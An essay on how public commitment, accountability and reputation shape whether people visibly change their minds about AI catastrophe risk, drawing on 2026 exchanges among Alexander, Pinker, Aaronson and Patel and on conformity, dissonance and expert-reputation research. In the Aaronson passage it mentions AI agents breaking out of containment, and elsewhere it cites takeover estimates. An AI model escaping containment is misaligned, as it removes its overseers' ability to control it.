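# Public commitment, reputation and changes of mind about AI risk

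## What is a visible update, and where would one appear?

AI risk here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. People have argued about it in public for well over a decade. The concerned camp gives such a catastrophe a substantial probability this century, and the sceptical camp gives it a very low one. In September 2026, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, that people inside the industry had revived the argument. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development, days after two former Anthropic safety researchers complained that existential threats were getting too little attention.

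Two statements from November 2026 show how far apart the camps remain. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers proceed without precautions that slow them down. A week later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) ridiculed a published scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He linked the essay to the scepticism of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

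Neither camp is fringe. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On the sceptical side, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends a moderate position. He describes his opponents as expecting AI to automate AI research within a few years, become far more capable than any human soon afterwards ("superintelligence"), and transform the world shortly after. Williams doubts the speed and the scale, but grants that he knows of no conclusive argument against the view and that the best sceptical arguments do not undermine its general direction.

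A person can accept everything on Williams's list and still expect things to go well. Someone may therefore greatly change their view of how soon powerful AI will arrive while barely changing their view of whether it will end in catastrophe.

### Terms

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. An update is a change in credence after new evidence or argument. It can be large or tiny, and can move the person towards an opponent's view or away from it.

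A concession is a statement, made in an exchange, that the other side is right on some point. Concessions and updates often occur separately. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because, he wrote, such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that in-person debates are bad for finding the truth, and added that he had not proposed one for that purpose. This concession did not require anyone to change their credence in an AI catastrophe. People also change their minds because of the news, or a conversation with a friend, and never tell an opponent that the opponent was right.

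An update is visible if the person states it where outsiders can read or hear it, and private if they have not stated it publicly. A person's belief and their public statement can each change without the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | The public statement moved | The public statement did not move |
|---|---|---|
| The belief moved | Visible update | Private update |
| The belief did not move | New wording, old view | No update |

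### The four cases

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a clear, visible update. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers in the concerned camp, he wrote that he was "not nearly as confident about the doom scenario" as they were. In September 2026, the news was full of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. That month, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) declared that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in their lifetimes and that he had been wrong. He explained that he had changed his mind because, twenty years earlier, he and his colleagues used to say they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems, and now AI agents had done so.

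Aaronson frankly conceded that the problem was important, but he gave no probability of disaster, so a reader learns the direction of his update and very little about its size.

Private updates are harder to illustrate because outsiders usually hear of them only after they become public. Patel's change of mind is a partial example. On 13 November, Patel (2026) announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. He dated the change to the previous three months and mentioned debating the question "both on and off the podcast". For some of that time, his views had presumably changed more than his audience could have known. The essay was about timing, though, and he did not present it as a new estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

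In a follow-up recording, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalled that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still thought so, but he had made a large update on the question that argument was supposed to bear on. A listener who waited for him to retract the argument would have missed the update.

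Aaronson describes a habit that falls between a private and a visible update. He complains that some people deny AI will ever do a certain thing and then, once it has, say that of course it can and that nobody ever said otherwise. They state their new view publicly but don't acknowledge that it changed, so an outsider can discover the change only by finding their earlier statements. Aaronson names no one, so his complaint is weak evidence about how common the habit is.

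In his September letter, Pinker changed his wording but not his view. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, called his admiration for Alexander immense, and distinguished attacks on an idea from attacks on a person. But in the same paragraph he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". A more troubling possibility is that people can profess a new view under social pressure without believing it, whether they announce that they have become worried or that they have calmed down.

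Each camp offers a possible example of the last case, no update at all. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced a statement in which Pinker called discussions of the existential threat from AI "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI, among other things. His 2018 book and his 2026 essay take much the same line. On the concerned side, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observed that the world Christiano now describes is, except for the timing, remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano's account of how things go wrong has stayed the same, but his timing has changed a lot. He says that a hypothetical risk at some future point has become a severe one within six to twelve months.

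Both men belong in this cell only provisionally. Outsiders can see only a series of similar statements, and a person who had changed his mind without saying so would leave the same record.

### An update that words cannot show

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance of AI catastrophe. She debates a sceptic, finds one of the arguments good, and lowers her estimate to 12%. She told people before the debate that "the risk is serious", and she keeps telling them so afterwards. She is being truthful both times, since even a 12% chance is serious by any ordinary standard. Someone reading a transcript of everything she said would not see that her estimate had fallen by two fifths.

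The size of the shift is easier to judge in odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 12% is odds of 3 to 22. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the new odds by multiplying the old odds by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. To go from 20% to 12%, she must have heard evidence about 1.8 times as likely if the catastrophe does not happen as if it does, which is a fairly large shift for one conversation.

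Now suppose she would stop calling the risk "serious" if her estimate fell below 5%. To get there from 20%, she would need evidence more than 4.75 times as likely in a world without the catastrophe as in a world with it. Someone who started at 6% could drop the word after falling to 4%, which takes evidence only about 1.5 times as likely. The second person would look more open-minded despite having learned less. When people describe a risk only in words, others can see an update only if it crosses the threshold for using a word, so people who start far from that threshold will seem immovable however carefully they listen.

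In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Patel summarises their answers as about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. He also reports that they agreed the difference is not huge, and that either probability makes the situation wild enough to demand a proper plan. Someone could therefore move from 50% to 20%, which would take evidence four times as likely if the event is not coming as if it is, and still state the shared conclusion in the same words.

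Numbers make an update easier to see, if people give them and attach them to the same question. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, drawing the two figures from separate posts. Readers can at least ask whether Alexander changed his mind between the posts or framed the question differently. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary, Pinker dismissed such odds as "moods with decimal points". He may well be right that the decimals are spurious. But a writer who rejects numerical odds has no way to record a small update, so readers could not tell if his view of the risk went from negligible to slight.

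### The records

Several recorded exchanges give an outsider the chance to look for concessions and updates:

- In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" of rapid self-improvement, at an event hosted by the trading firm Jane Street, according to a sponsor's note in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).
- In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published long written conversations between him and other researchers, Christiano among them.
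- In 2022 Pinker, Aaronson, Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in writing about what larger AI models would be able to do.
- In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which concerned and sceptical participants worked together under agreed rules to find the source of their disagreement.
- In the autumn of 2026 Alexander and Pinker exchanged open letters, which led to Pinker's November essay.
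- In November 2026 Erdil and Kokotajlo held their discussion on Patel's podcast.

Aaronson and Patel each announced his change of mind in a piece he wrote under his own name, at a time he chose, rather than in a debate. Two cases are weak evidence about other people, but they are reason enough to search essays and later interviews as well as debate transcripts.

### Why a concession might be missing

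When a long exchange ends and nobody has given ground on the main question, at least five explanations are available.

- No persuasion took place. The person heard the argument, thought it weak or had met it before, and kept the same credence for that reason.
- Commitment froze the belief. The person had made a public commitment, which means stating a position in a way that others can identify and remember, and this made the belief itself harder to move.
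- The belief moved and the person hid it.
- The belief moved later, after the recording had stopped.
- The belief moved by too little to be worth mentioning, as in the step from 20% to 12%.

More than one of these can be true of the same person. Someone might find most of an argument weak, shift slightly because of the rest, and see no reason to mention it.

The dispute between Alexander and Pinker shows how hard it is for an outsider to choose among these explanations. Alexander compares remarks Pinker made in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about the limits of AI with what later models could do, and concludes that Pinker is "just being stubborn", which is in effect the second explanation. Pinker's writings suggest the first. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have taught it, so on his view a more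 capable model does not bring an all-powerful one much closer. Alexander's list, though an opponent's selection of quotations, does damage Pinker's record as a forecaster of capabilities. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a sceptic can admit to having underestimated the models and still find the rest of the argument for extinction implausible.

If Pinker's private credence turned out to be exactly what it was in 2018, that would rule out a hidden, delayed or small change, but it would not distinguish stubbornness from honest disagreement. That would require knowing what he would have concluded from the same arguments if he had never taken a public position. Nobody can observe this for Pinker, but psychologists can randomly assign people to state a view publicly or keep it to themselves, and then show both groups the same evidence.

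## Does stating a view publicly make it harder to change?

Deutsch and Gerard, two psychologists at New York University, reported an experiment close to this one in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), although the only evidence they gave people was other people's answers. They gave 101 students a task devised by Solomon Asch, which was to pick the one of three lines that was the same length as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see. Each student did 18 trials with the lines in view and 18 from memory, a few seconds after the lines had gone. The students also learned the answers of several supposed fellow students, which were unanimous and plainly wrong on 24 of the 36 trials.

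In the face-to-face version, the student sat with three accomplices of the experimenters and everyone answered aloud. In the anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while an accomplice controlled the lights that supposedly showed the others' answers.

Some students in each version wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's. Some used an unsigned sheet, which the experimenters said nobody would collect, and others used a signed sheet, which they knew the experimenters would collect. In the anonymous version only, others wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it clean after every trial. The table gives the average number of errors, out of 24, that agreed with the false majority.

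| What the student wrote first | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Answer on an erasable pad | not tried | 3.90 |
| Answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Answer on a signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing their answers on paper cut the students' errors by between two thirds and three quarters. Signing them made no difference when partitions separated the students, and face to face, those who signed made slightly more errors than those who did not. If public commitment means putting one's name to a view, this experiment gives no evidence that it adds to the effect of writing the view down.

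Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with unsigned sheets felt watched anyway, because someone else could read their written answers. The pad removed that worry and much of the protection, and errors fell by only about a third. On this reading, part of the effect comes from deciding on an answer and recording it, but a larger part comes from the sense that others might see the record. This explanation is reasonable, but the experimenters did not test it. Unlike the pad, the sheet also kept students' earlier answers in front of them, which might have steadied them even if they weren't thinking of an audience. Each condition had only 11 to 15 students.

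Psychologists also still use two terms from the experiment. Normative influence is pressure to meet someone's expectations, and informational influence is treating what others say as evidence about the world. Deutsch and Gerard counted pressure from a person's expectations of herself as normative too. A student who had written "B" was therefore under normative pressure from the majority to say "C" and from her own record to say "B". According to BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming*, a psychology textbook, informational influence normally changes what people privately believe. Normative influence can lead people to say they agree when they don't.

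In another condition, a small change was enough to create a sense of membership. The experimenters told 15 of the anonymous students that they belonged to a group, and that the five most accurate of twenty such groups would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice the 5.92 of comparable students without a group. Every error counted against the group, so going along with the others' wrong answers could only hurt its chances, yet seven of the 15 mentioned unprompted that they had felt an obligation to the other members. The prize may also have made the others' answers look more careful, in which case some of the increase was informational.

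The students wrote down correct answers, and commitment helped them keep those answers against a majority that was wrong, so the low numbers in the table shouldn't be read as closed-mindedness. No student wrote down a wrong answer and then had the chance to correct it, and the majority gave only letters, without any reasons for them.

The experimenters also recorded students' answers, not their beliefs. Some of those who named the wrong line presumably saw that it was wrong, and a written answer made such insincere concessions rarer. An expert with a long public record may likewise be harder to bully into professing a view she does not hold, which would make any later change of mind more credible.

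Students who began with the memory series, where it is easier to be unsure, made an average of 5.71 errors over the whole session, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that yielding once made people more willing to yield again.

Asch's basic result has held up reasonably well. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, another textbook, reports that repeats of the line task show some decline in North American conformity after the 1950s but still find a considerable amount wherever researchers try it. These repeats support the top row of the table, but they don't establish that writing answers on a sheet of paper would still have the effect it had in 1955.

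### Looking consistent and being convinced

The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized this idea as the consistency principle. He argued that people who have taken a stand feel pressure, from themselves and from others, to act in line with it. In his account, the pressure is strongest when they took the stand actively, publicly, voluntarily and with some effort. An author who has spent years on a book about AI risk meets all of these conditions.

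The principle covers both wanting to look consistent and becoming more convinced of what one has said. Suppose a sceptic has said on stage that the risk is negligible and then meets an argument she cannot immediately answer. If she only wants to look consistent, she privately comes to think the risk is higher but goes on calling it negligible in public, and she would report the change in an anonymous questionnaire. If the commitment has hardened her belief, she finds a fault in the argument that she would otherwise have missed, and her anonymous answer stays the same.

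The questionnaire also provides no evidence if the fault is real, so testing whether public commitment makes views harder to change requires a comparison group of people who never committed themselves publicly.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, is the best-known account of how a belief could harden. Dissonance is the unpleasant state of holding two thoughts that clash, such as "I have told thousands of people not to worry" and "there may be something to worry about". People want to relieve it, and since they can't take back a public statement, it is often easier to make their belief fit the statement or to decide that the new argument is weak. The theory predicts a change in what the person privately believes, whereas someone who only wants to look consistent can do so without that change.

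### Having to defend a position

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist later known for his work on forecasting, tried to find out how commitment affects thinking. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four controversies of the time: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. In the control condition, which made up a quarter of the design, answers were confidential. The other participants expected to explain and justify their opinions to another person in a taped conversation. Some knew that this person was liberal, some knew that the person was conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the person's views.

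Half the participants spent a few minutes writing down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their position on rating scales. The other half marked their position first and wrote their thoughts afterwards. Everyone knew before taking a position whether they would have to defend it.

The researchers then scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve it but worried about executing the innocent scored 3, and higher scores required connecting such considerations to each other. The scale measures the structure of the reasoning, regardless of which side it favours.

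| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected no audience, taking a position first made no reliable difference to how complex their thoughts were, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to simplify them at least a little. People who had not yet taken a position and expected to face a stranger with unknown views produced the most complex thoughts. Those who expected the same audience but had already taken a position scored 0.66 lower on complexity, about a third of the distance between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two. Tetlock and colleagues call the committed group's behaviour defensive bolstering, which means putting one's mental effort into finding reasons why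 one is right.

Commitment may have hardened the participants' beliefs, or they may only have been preparing to defend them. The first explanation gets some support from the experimenters' promise to keep the written thoughts confidential, since the thoughts were simpler even though the discussion partner would never read them. But a person who is about to defend a position has a practical reason to rehearse the case for it, and may put doubts aside temporarily without losing them. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their data fit both explanations. They never offered the participants new evidence, so they could not observe whether the bolstered opinions had become harder to change. Simpler thoughts are also not necessarily worse, since some positions do have most of the good reasons on their side.

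Expecting an audience also shifted the answers of people who had not yet committed themselves. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal answer, those who thought about the issue before answering averaged 5.49 when they expected a liberal listener, 4.37 when they expected a conservative and 4.80 when they expected nobody. Those who had to answer immediately showed no reliable shift. Tetlock and colleagues infer that the first group had imagined how the listener saw the issue and that this had influenced their own view somewhat, so they were not simply telling the listener what he or she wanted to hear.

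Personality explained much less than circumstances did. People who scored high on a test of dogmatism wrote down somewhat simpler thoughts overall, but they were no more likely than others to bolster a position after taking it. This is a reason not to infer that someone has a rigid personality from how they perform in a debate.

Tetlock and colleagues review two older findings that come closer to public controversy. Negotiators find it harder to compromise when they must justify the deal to the people they represent, most plausibly because they fear looking weak. In a 1979 experiment, Fox and Staw found that decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

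In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought only under rather special conditions. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) returns to the question of when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For it to improve judgement, he said, people must expect questions from an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and must feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before.

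The right kind of accountability can improve people's judgment. In a 2011 chapter for the National Academies, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers cite studies in which accountability made people take contrary evidence more seriously and improved the calibration of their probability estimates, meaning how well their stated percentages matched what happened. They also cite studies in which it made people more defensive and more inclined to keep putting money into failing projects.

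A well-known participant in the AI-risk debate is seldom in the favourable position. Pinker's readers know what he thinks about existential risk, and he knows roughly what most of them think. Yudkowsky's followers know his view even better. When either of them answers a critic, he is in the right-hand column of the table above, because he has been stating positions for decades and is responding to a named opponent.

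### Does dissonance harden beliefs?

Much of the confidence that people change their beliefs to fit their actions comes from induced-compliance experiments. A researcher has students write an essay supporting a position they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, and then asks their opinion of that position. Some students are told they can refuse, while the others are just told to write it. According to dissonance theory, the students who were told they could refuse have no excuse for what they wrote, so they feel more dissonance and move their opinion further towards the essay's position.

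A typical experiment of this type had about 20 people in each condition. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it on a very different scale, with 39 laboratories in 19 countries and 4,898 recruits, of whom 3,822 remained for the main comparison. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten people in each group and had found an enormous effect of 2.40 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Typical effects in social psychology are between 0.3 and 0.45.)

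The students rated their agreement with the unpopular policy from 1 to 9. Those who wrote in favour of it after a reminder that they could refuse averaged 2.60, and those who were instructed to write in favour of it averaged 2.66. The reminder had worked, because students who received it reported feeling much freer to decline. Freedom of choice had long been central to the theory, but in this test, the largest so far, the difference was practically zero and slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

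However, students who argued for the policy viewed it about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourably than a comparison group who wrote about other topics and averaged 2.14. In the laboratories that had asked students for their opinions beforehand, agreement rose by about one point among those who wrote for the policy and by about half a point among those who did not.

Vaidis and colleagues discuss whether dissonance explains this smaller effect. The students who argued against their own view did report more discomfort and conflict than the comparison group. But among those with a free choice, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to the policy, the opposite of what would be expected if they had changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. The team could not rule out the more ordinary explanation that students spent five minutes inventing arguments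 for the policy and found some of them persuasive.

Self-persuasion would matter in a long controversy even if dissonance did not. Someone who has written forty essays against AI catastrophe, or forty warning of it, has spent much more time producing arguments for one side than for the other. That could entrench their view even without an audience, vanity or discomfort. The laboratory evidence for this here is a shift of half a point on a nine-point scale, measured minutes after the task among people who started out opposed to the side they argued, so it can't simply be scaled up to estimate the effect of writing forty essays.

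The replication weakens one leading explanation of why commitment might make beliefs harder to change, though commitment may still have that effect. It did not test public commitment, because every student wrote in a cubicle and the team did not vary who would know about the essay.

### A failed prophecy, re-examined

The most famous case outside the laboratory of people holding to a committed belief despite the evidence is a small flying-saucer group in Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that after the flood did not come, the believers became more convinced than before and began to seek converts, though they had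 previously avoided publicity.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and with magazines of the period. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Its members wrote to editors, planned a book and lectured teenage visitors about being among the elect. The researchers knew about the recruiting at the time, and noted on 19 December, two days before the flood was due, that it was becoming organised. Kelly also concludes that the group soon dissolved and that Martin recanted.

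Riecken, an undercover psychologist, also took part in the events of the night itself. He had let the group treat him as a figure of high spiritual rank, "Brother Henry". When the aliens failed to come, he told Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his university post over his beliefs, that his own faith was wavering, and begged for help. Laughead responded by describing everything he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." This is a clear statement of commitment overriding evidence, but Laughead made it in response to Riecken's plea. Martin wrote her new message, that the group's goodness had averted the flood, after Riecken came back into the house and declared that his doubts had gone.

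Kelly's evidence on the recruiting and the interference is strong, because the researchers wrote much of it themselves. It is less clear how far the members gave up their beliefs. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objected that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the failure. The same article describes Martin's recantation as qualified. She suggested that the promised ascent might have been spiritual, and later granted that nobody can predict such things to the day. Kelly replies that belief in UFOs in general was never at issue, since Festinger and his colleagues had set out to study what became of the specific prophecy.

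Both can be right, because Martin gave up a dated prediction but kept the worldview behind it. Whether that counts as changing her mind depends on which of the two an observer asks about. Alexander and Pinker disagree in a similar way about how a failed forecast of AI's abilities should affect a sceptic's general outlook.

The case has a small place in the AI-risk debate. A participant in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Yudkowsky relied on the book for "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", an essay on how groups become more extreme when their doubters leave. A participant also remarked that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail and kept spreading it, as it had accused the believers of doing.

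Later researchers who studied other groups whose prophecies failed mostly did not find the surge in recruiting either. Kelly cites a 1962 study of Pentecostals, a 1983 study of a Baha'i group and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses. In the Baha'i group, the failure reduced both numbers and conviction. So even people who had made extreme public commitments, sometimes giving up their jobs, often did respond when the failure was plain enough.

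### From line lengths to AI risk

The experiments are most informative about the moment of debate. Tetlock and colleagues recreated its main features in a laboratory, where participants had already taken a position and expected to have to justify it to a listener. Under those conditions, ordinary people with little at stake produced more one-sided thoughts. It would be surprising if experts who have written books were immune. Their record is also far more durable than a sheet of paper, as Alexander's list of Pinker's old remarks shows.

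Uncertainty probably makes commitment matter more. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who had not committed to an answer gave way to the group more often when they judged lines from memory than when they could see them. Writing the answer down shrank or removed that difference. Nobody can yet check whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe the way a student can check a line by looking again, so an expert who feels unsure has little to rely on except her earlier reasoning and other people's opinions.

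Other features of the experiments don't apply well to the debate about AI risk. The participants had committed to their views only minutes earlier, with hardly any thought. Someone who has argued about AI for fifteen years has already met most of the arguments and, ideally, taken them into account. An argument that lowered her estimate of the risk in 2015 gives her no reason to lower it again in 2026. She will have a good reason not to change her mind, but she will look as immovable as someone held back by a public commitment.

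Experts also choose whether to commit themselves publicly. People who feel sure are more likely to write a book or accept an invitation to debate, so public figures would probably be harder to move than their quieter colleagues even if publicity had no effect. The experiment still needed would recruit people who know the subject but have not spoken publicly about it, randomly assign half to publish a probability under their own names, give everyone the same new arguments, and then collect a second probability confidentially. If the published half changed their confidential estimates less, public commitment would have made their beliefs harder to change. If they moved as far as the others in confidence but not in public, commitment would have affected only what they were willing to say publicly.

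Pressure to be consistent can also lead a person to change her mind, depending on what she committed to. Aaronson had said years in advance what would make him worry, so once he thought it had happened, staying calm would have been inconsistent. A person who has publicly promised only to be calm, or only to be alarmed, has no such pressure to change.

The laboratory participants stood to gain only their own comfort and a stranger's good opinion by sticking to their stated views. Experts also have careers and followings to consider, so they may have calculated reasons to repeat a view whether or not they still hold it.

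## When does an expert gain by repeating a view she doubts?

Most people who follow the dispute about AI risk can't check the arguments themselves, so they also judge the people making them. Anyone can notice whether an expert has changed her answer. Economists have modeled when this gives her a reason to repeat a view she has come to doubt. The experts in these models update their beliefs correctly in private, with no psychological hardening, and then choose what to say.

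Suppose half the experts in a field are strong and half are weak, and the audience can't tell them apart. Each expert answers the same yes-or-no question twice. Before each answer, she privately sees a new, independent piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 90% of the time for strong experts and 60% of the time for weak ones. An honest expert reports the answer her latest piece of evidence points to.

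An expert's two pieces of evidence conflict when one is right and the other is wrong. This happens to 18% of strong experts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 48% of weak ones (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The table shows what an audience would see from 500 experts of each kind, first if everyone is honest, and then if weak experts hide five in eight of their conflicts by repeating their first answer.

| | Strong experts | Weak experts | Chance that such an expert is strong |
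|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest: reverses | 90 | 240 | 27% |
| Everyone honest: repeats | 410 | 260 | 61% |
| Weak experts hide 5 in 8: reverses | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Weak experts hide 5 in 8: repeats | 410 | 410 | 50% |

If everyone is honest, reversing cuts the audience's probability that an expert is strong from 50% to 27%, and repeating raises it to 61%. A weak expert whose evidence conflicts would therefore rather repeat. But as more weak experts do this, a reversal becomes weaker evidence that an expert is weak. If they hide a quarter of their conflicts, reversing gives 33% and repeating 56%. If they hide five in eight, both give 50%, and nobody gains by switching. If they hid three quarters, reversing would give 60% and repeating 48%, so some would go back to being honest. The hiding can therefore persist even if the audience knows exactly how common it is.

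Even in this example, which was built to produce hiding, only 150 of the 820 experts who repeat themselves at that point (about 18%) are hiding a conflict. The other 670 had no reason to change their minds, because both pieces of evidence pointed the same way. Experts who hide a conflict still think their first answer has an even chance of being right, because two equally good pieces of evidence that conflict cancel out.

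The example assumes that strong experts stay honest, though they neither gain nor lose by it when both reports leave the audience at 50%. In *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, Li (2007) studies a similar model where the truth comes out after the second report. Li proves that if the evidence gets no better between reports, both kinds of expert may always repeat themselves, in which case the second report adds no information.

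### When better experts reverse

In Prendergast and Stole's 1996 model, admitting an old mistake always hurts a manager's reputation. In Li's later model, evidence improves between reports, and it improves more for some experts than for others. Whether an expert gains by repeating a view she doubts then depends on how much more she trusts her new evidence than her old when the two conflict.

*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov 2026), which builds on Li's work, illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example. In it, 40% of forecasters are strong. Their evidence is right 82.5% of the time at first and 95% later, while weak forecasters' evidence improves less, from 55% to 62.5%. The truth then comes out, and the audience rewards each forecaster in proportion to the probability that she is strong. If everyone has reported honestly, that probability depends on her record.

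| Record | Chance that she is strong |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 60% |
| Wrong, then right | 28% |
| Right, then wrong | 12% |
| Wrong both times | 3% |

A forecaster who repeats her first answer ends up in either the top row or the bottom one, while one who reverses ends up in a row in between. A weak forecaster whose evidence conflicts gives her first answer a 42% chance of being right. On average, the audience will rate her 27% likely to be strong if she repeats it and 21% if she reverses, so she is tempted to repeat it. A strong forecaster in the same position gives her first answer only a 20% chance, because her new evidence is much better. The audience will rate her 15% likely to be strong on average if she repeats it and 25% if she reverses, so reversing is both honest and in her interest.

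As weak forecasters repeat themselves more often, repeating loses some of its value. Lukyanov calculates that they end up hiding between 22% and 25% of their conflicts. A forecaster who corrects herself still ends up below the 40% she started with, because she was wrong the first time and the correction only prevents a second error.

Li also shows that a reversal can raise an expert's standing before anyone knows the truth. Suppose again that half the experts are strong, with evidence that is right 70% of the time at first and 95% later, and that the weak experts' first evidence is no better than a coin toss. The first and later evidence then conflict for 32% of strong experts and 50% of weak ones. Once weak experts hide more than 36% of their conflicts by repeating their first view, most experts who reverse are strong. If they hide 40%, an expert who reverses has a 52% chance of being strong,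 and one who repeats has a 49% chance.

Li suggests that weak experts go on hiding conflicts, even when reversing looks better, because the rewards may be concentrated at the top, with a star earning far more than an expert of middling reputation. Being right both times is the surest way to become a star, and weak experts accept bad odds for a chance at it. Li expects such rewards where mistakes are extremely damaging, as in wars or major reforms. But in the numbers above, the advantage of reversing is only three percentage points, which an audience could easily miss.

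A few strong experts can distort the behaviour of everyone else. In one of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is strong. The other 999 begin with useless evidence and later receive evidence that is right 90% of the time, yet when the two conflict, they repeat their first report half the time.

Experts get credit for reversing only if strong experts' evidence improves relatively faster than weak experts' evidence. When the weak experts' evidence improves faster, both kinds may stick to their first report. If experts don't know how good they are, Li finds that consistency always looks better than reversing.

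Real forecasters do not always stick to their first answers. Li cites a 1996 study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann of forecasts of interest rates on US Treasury bills. The forecasters revised their forecasts too much, and those who made large revisions also made larger errors.

### A colleague's agreement

Lukyanov mainly asks whether a forecaster should see a colleague's first forecast before she revises her own. In his example, the colleague's forecast is right 66% of the time, so agreement nearly doubles the odds that her first answer is right. When the colleague agrees, a weak forecaster whose evidence conflicts becomes 59% confident in her first answer, up from 42%. She then repeats it in 53% to 55% of such cases, more than twice as often as without feedback. A strong forecaster still thinks her first answer has only about a one-in-three chance of being right, and revises it.

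At 59%, the weak forecaster's first answer is also her honest best guess. But repeating it hurts the person who has to make a decision from both forecasters' reports. That person will see the colleague's forecast anyway, and needs to know what her new evidence indicated. A forecaster who repeats her first answer because a colleague agreed with it passes on the colleague's opinion a second time and leaves out her own evidence.

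Lukyanov proposes that, until the forecaster has filed her revision, the organiser show her only some of the agreements and none of the disagreements. In the example, the best policy is to show about 71% of agreements. If she hears nothing, there is then about a 74% chance that her colleague disagreed, compared with 45% across all pairs. That casts just enough doubt on her first answer for a weak forecaster to report conflicting evidence. With two colleagues, the organiser can use a simpler rule and send a confirmation only when both agree with her. Either way, the forecaster has to know the rule and believe that the organiser will follow it.

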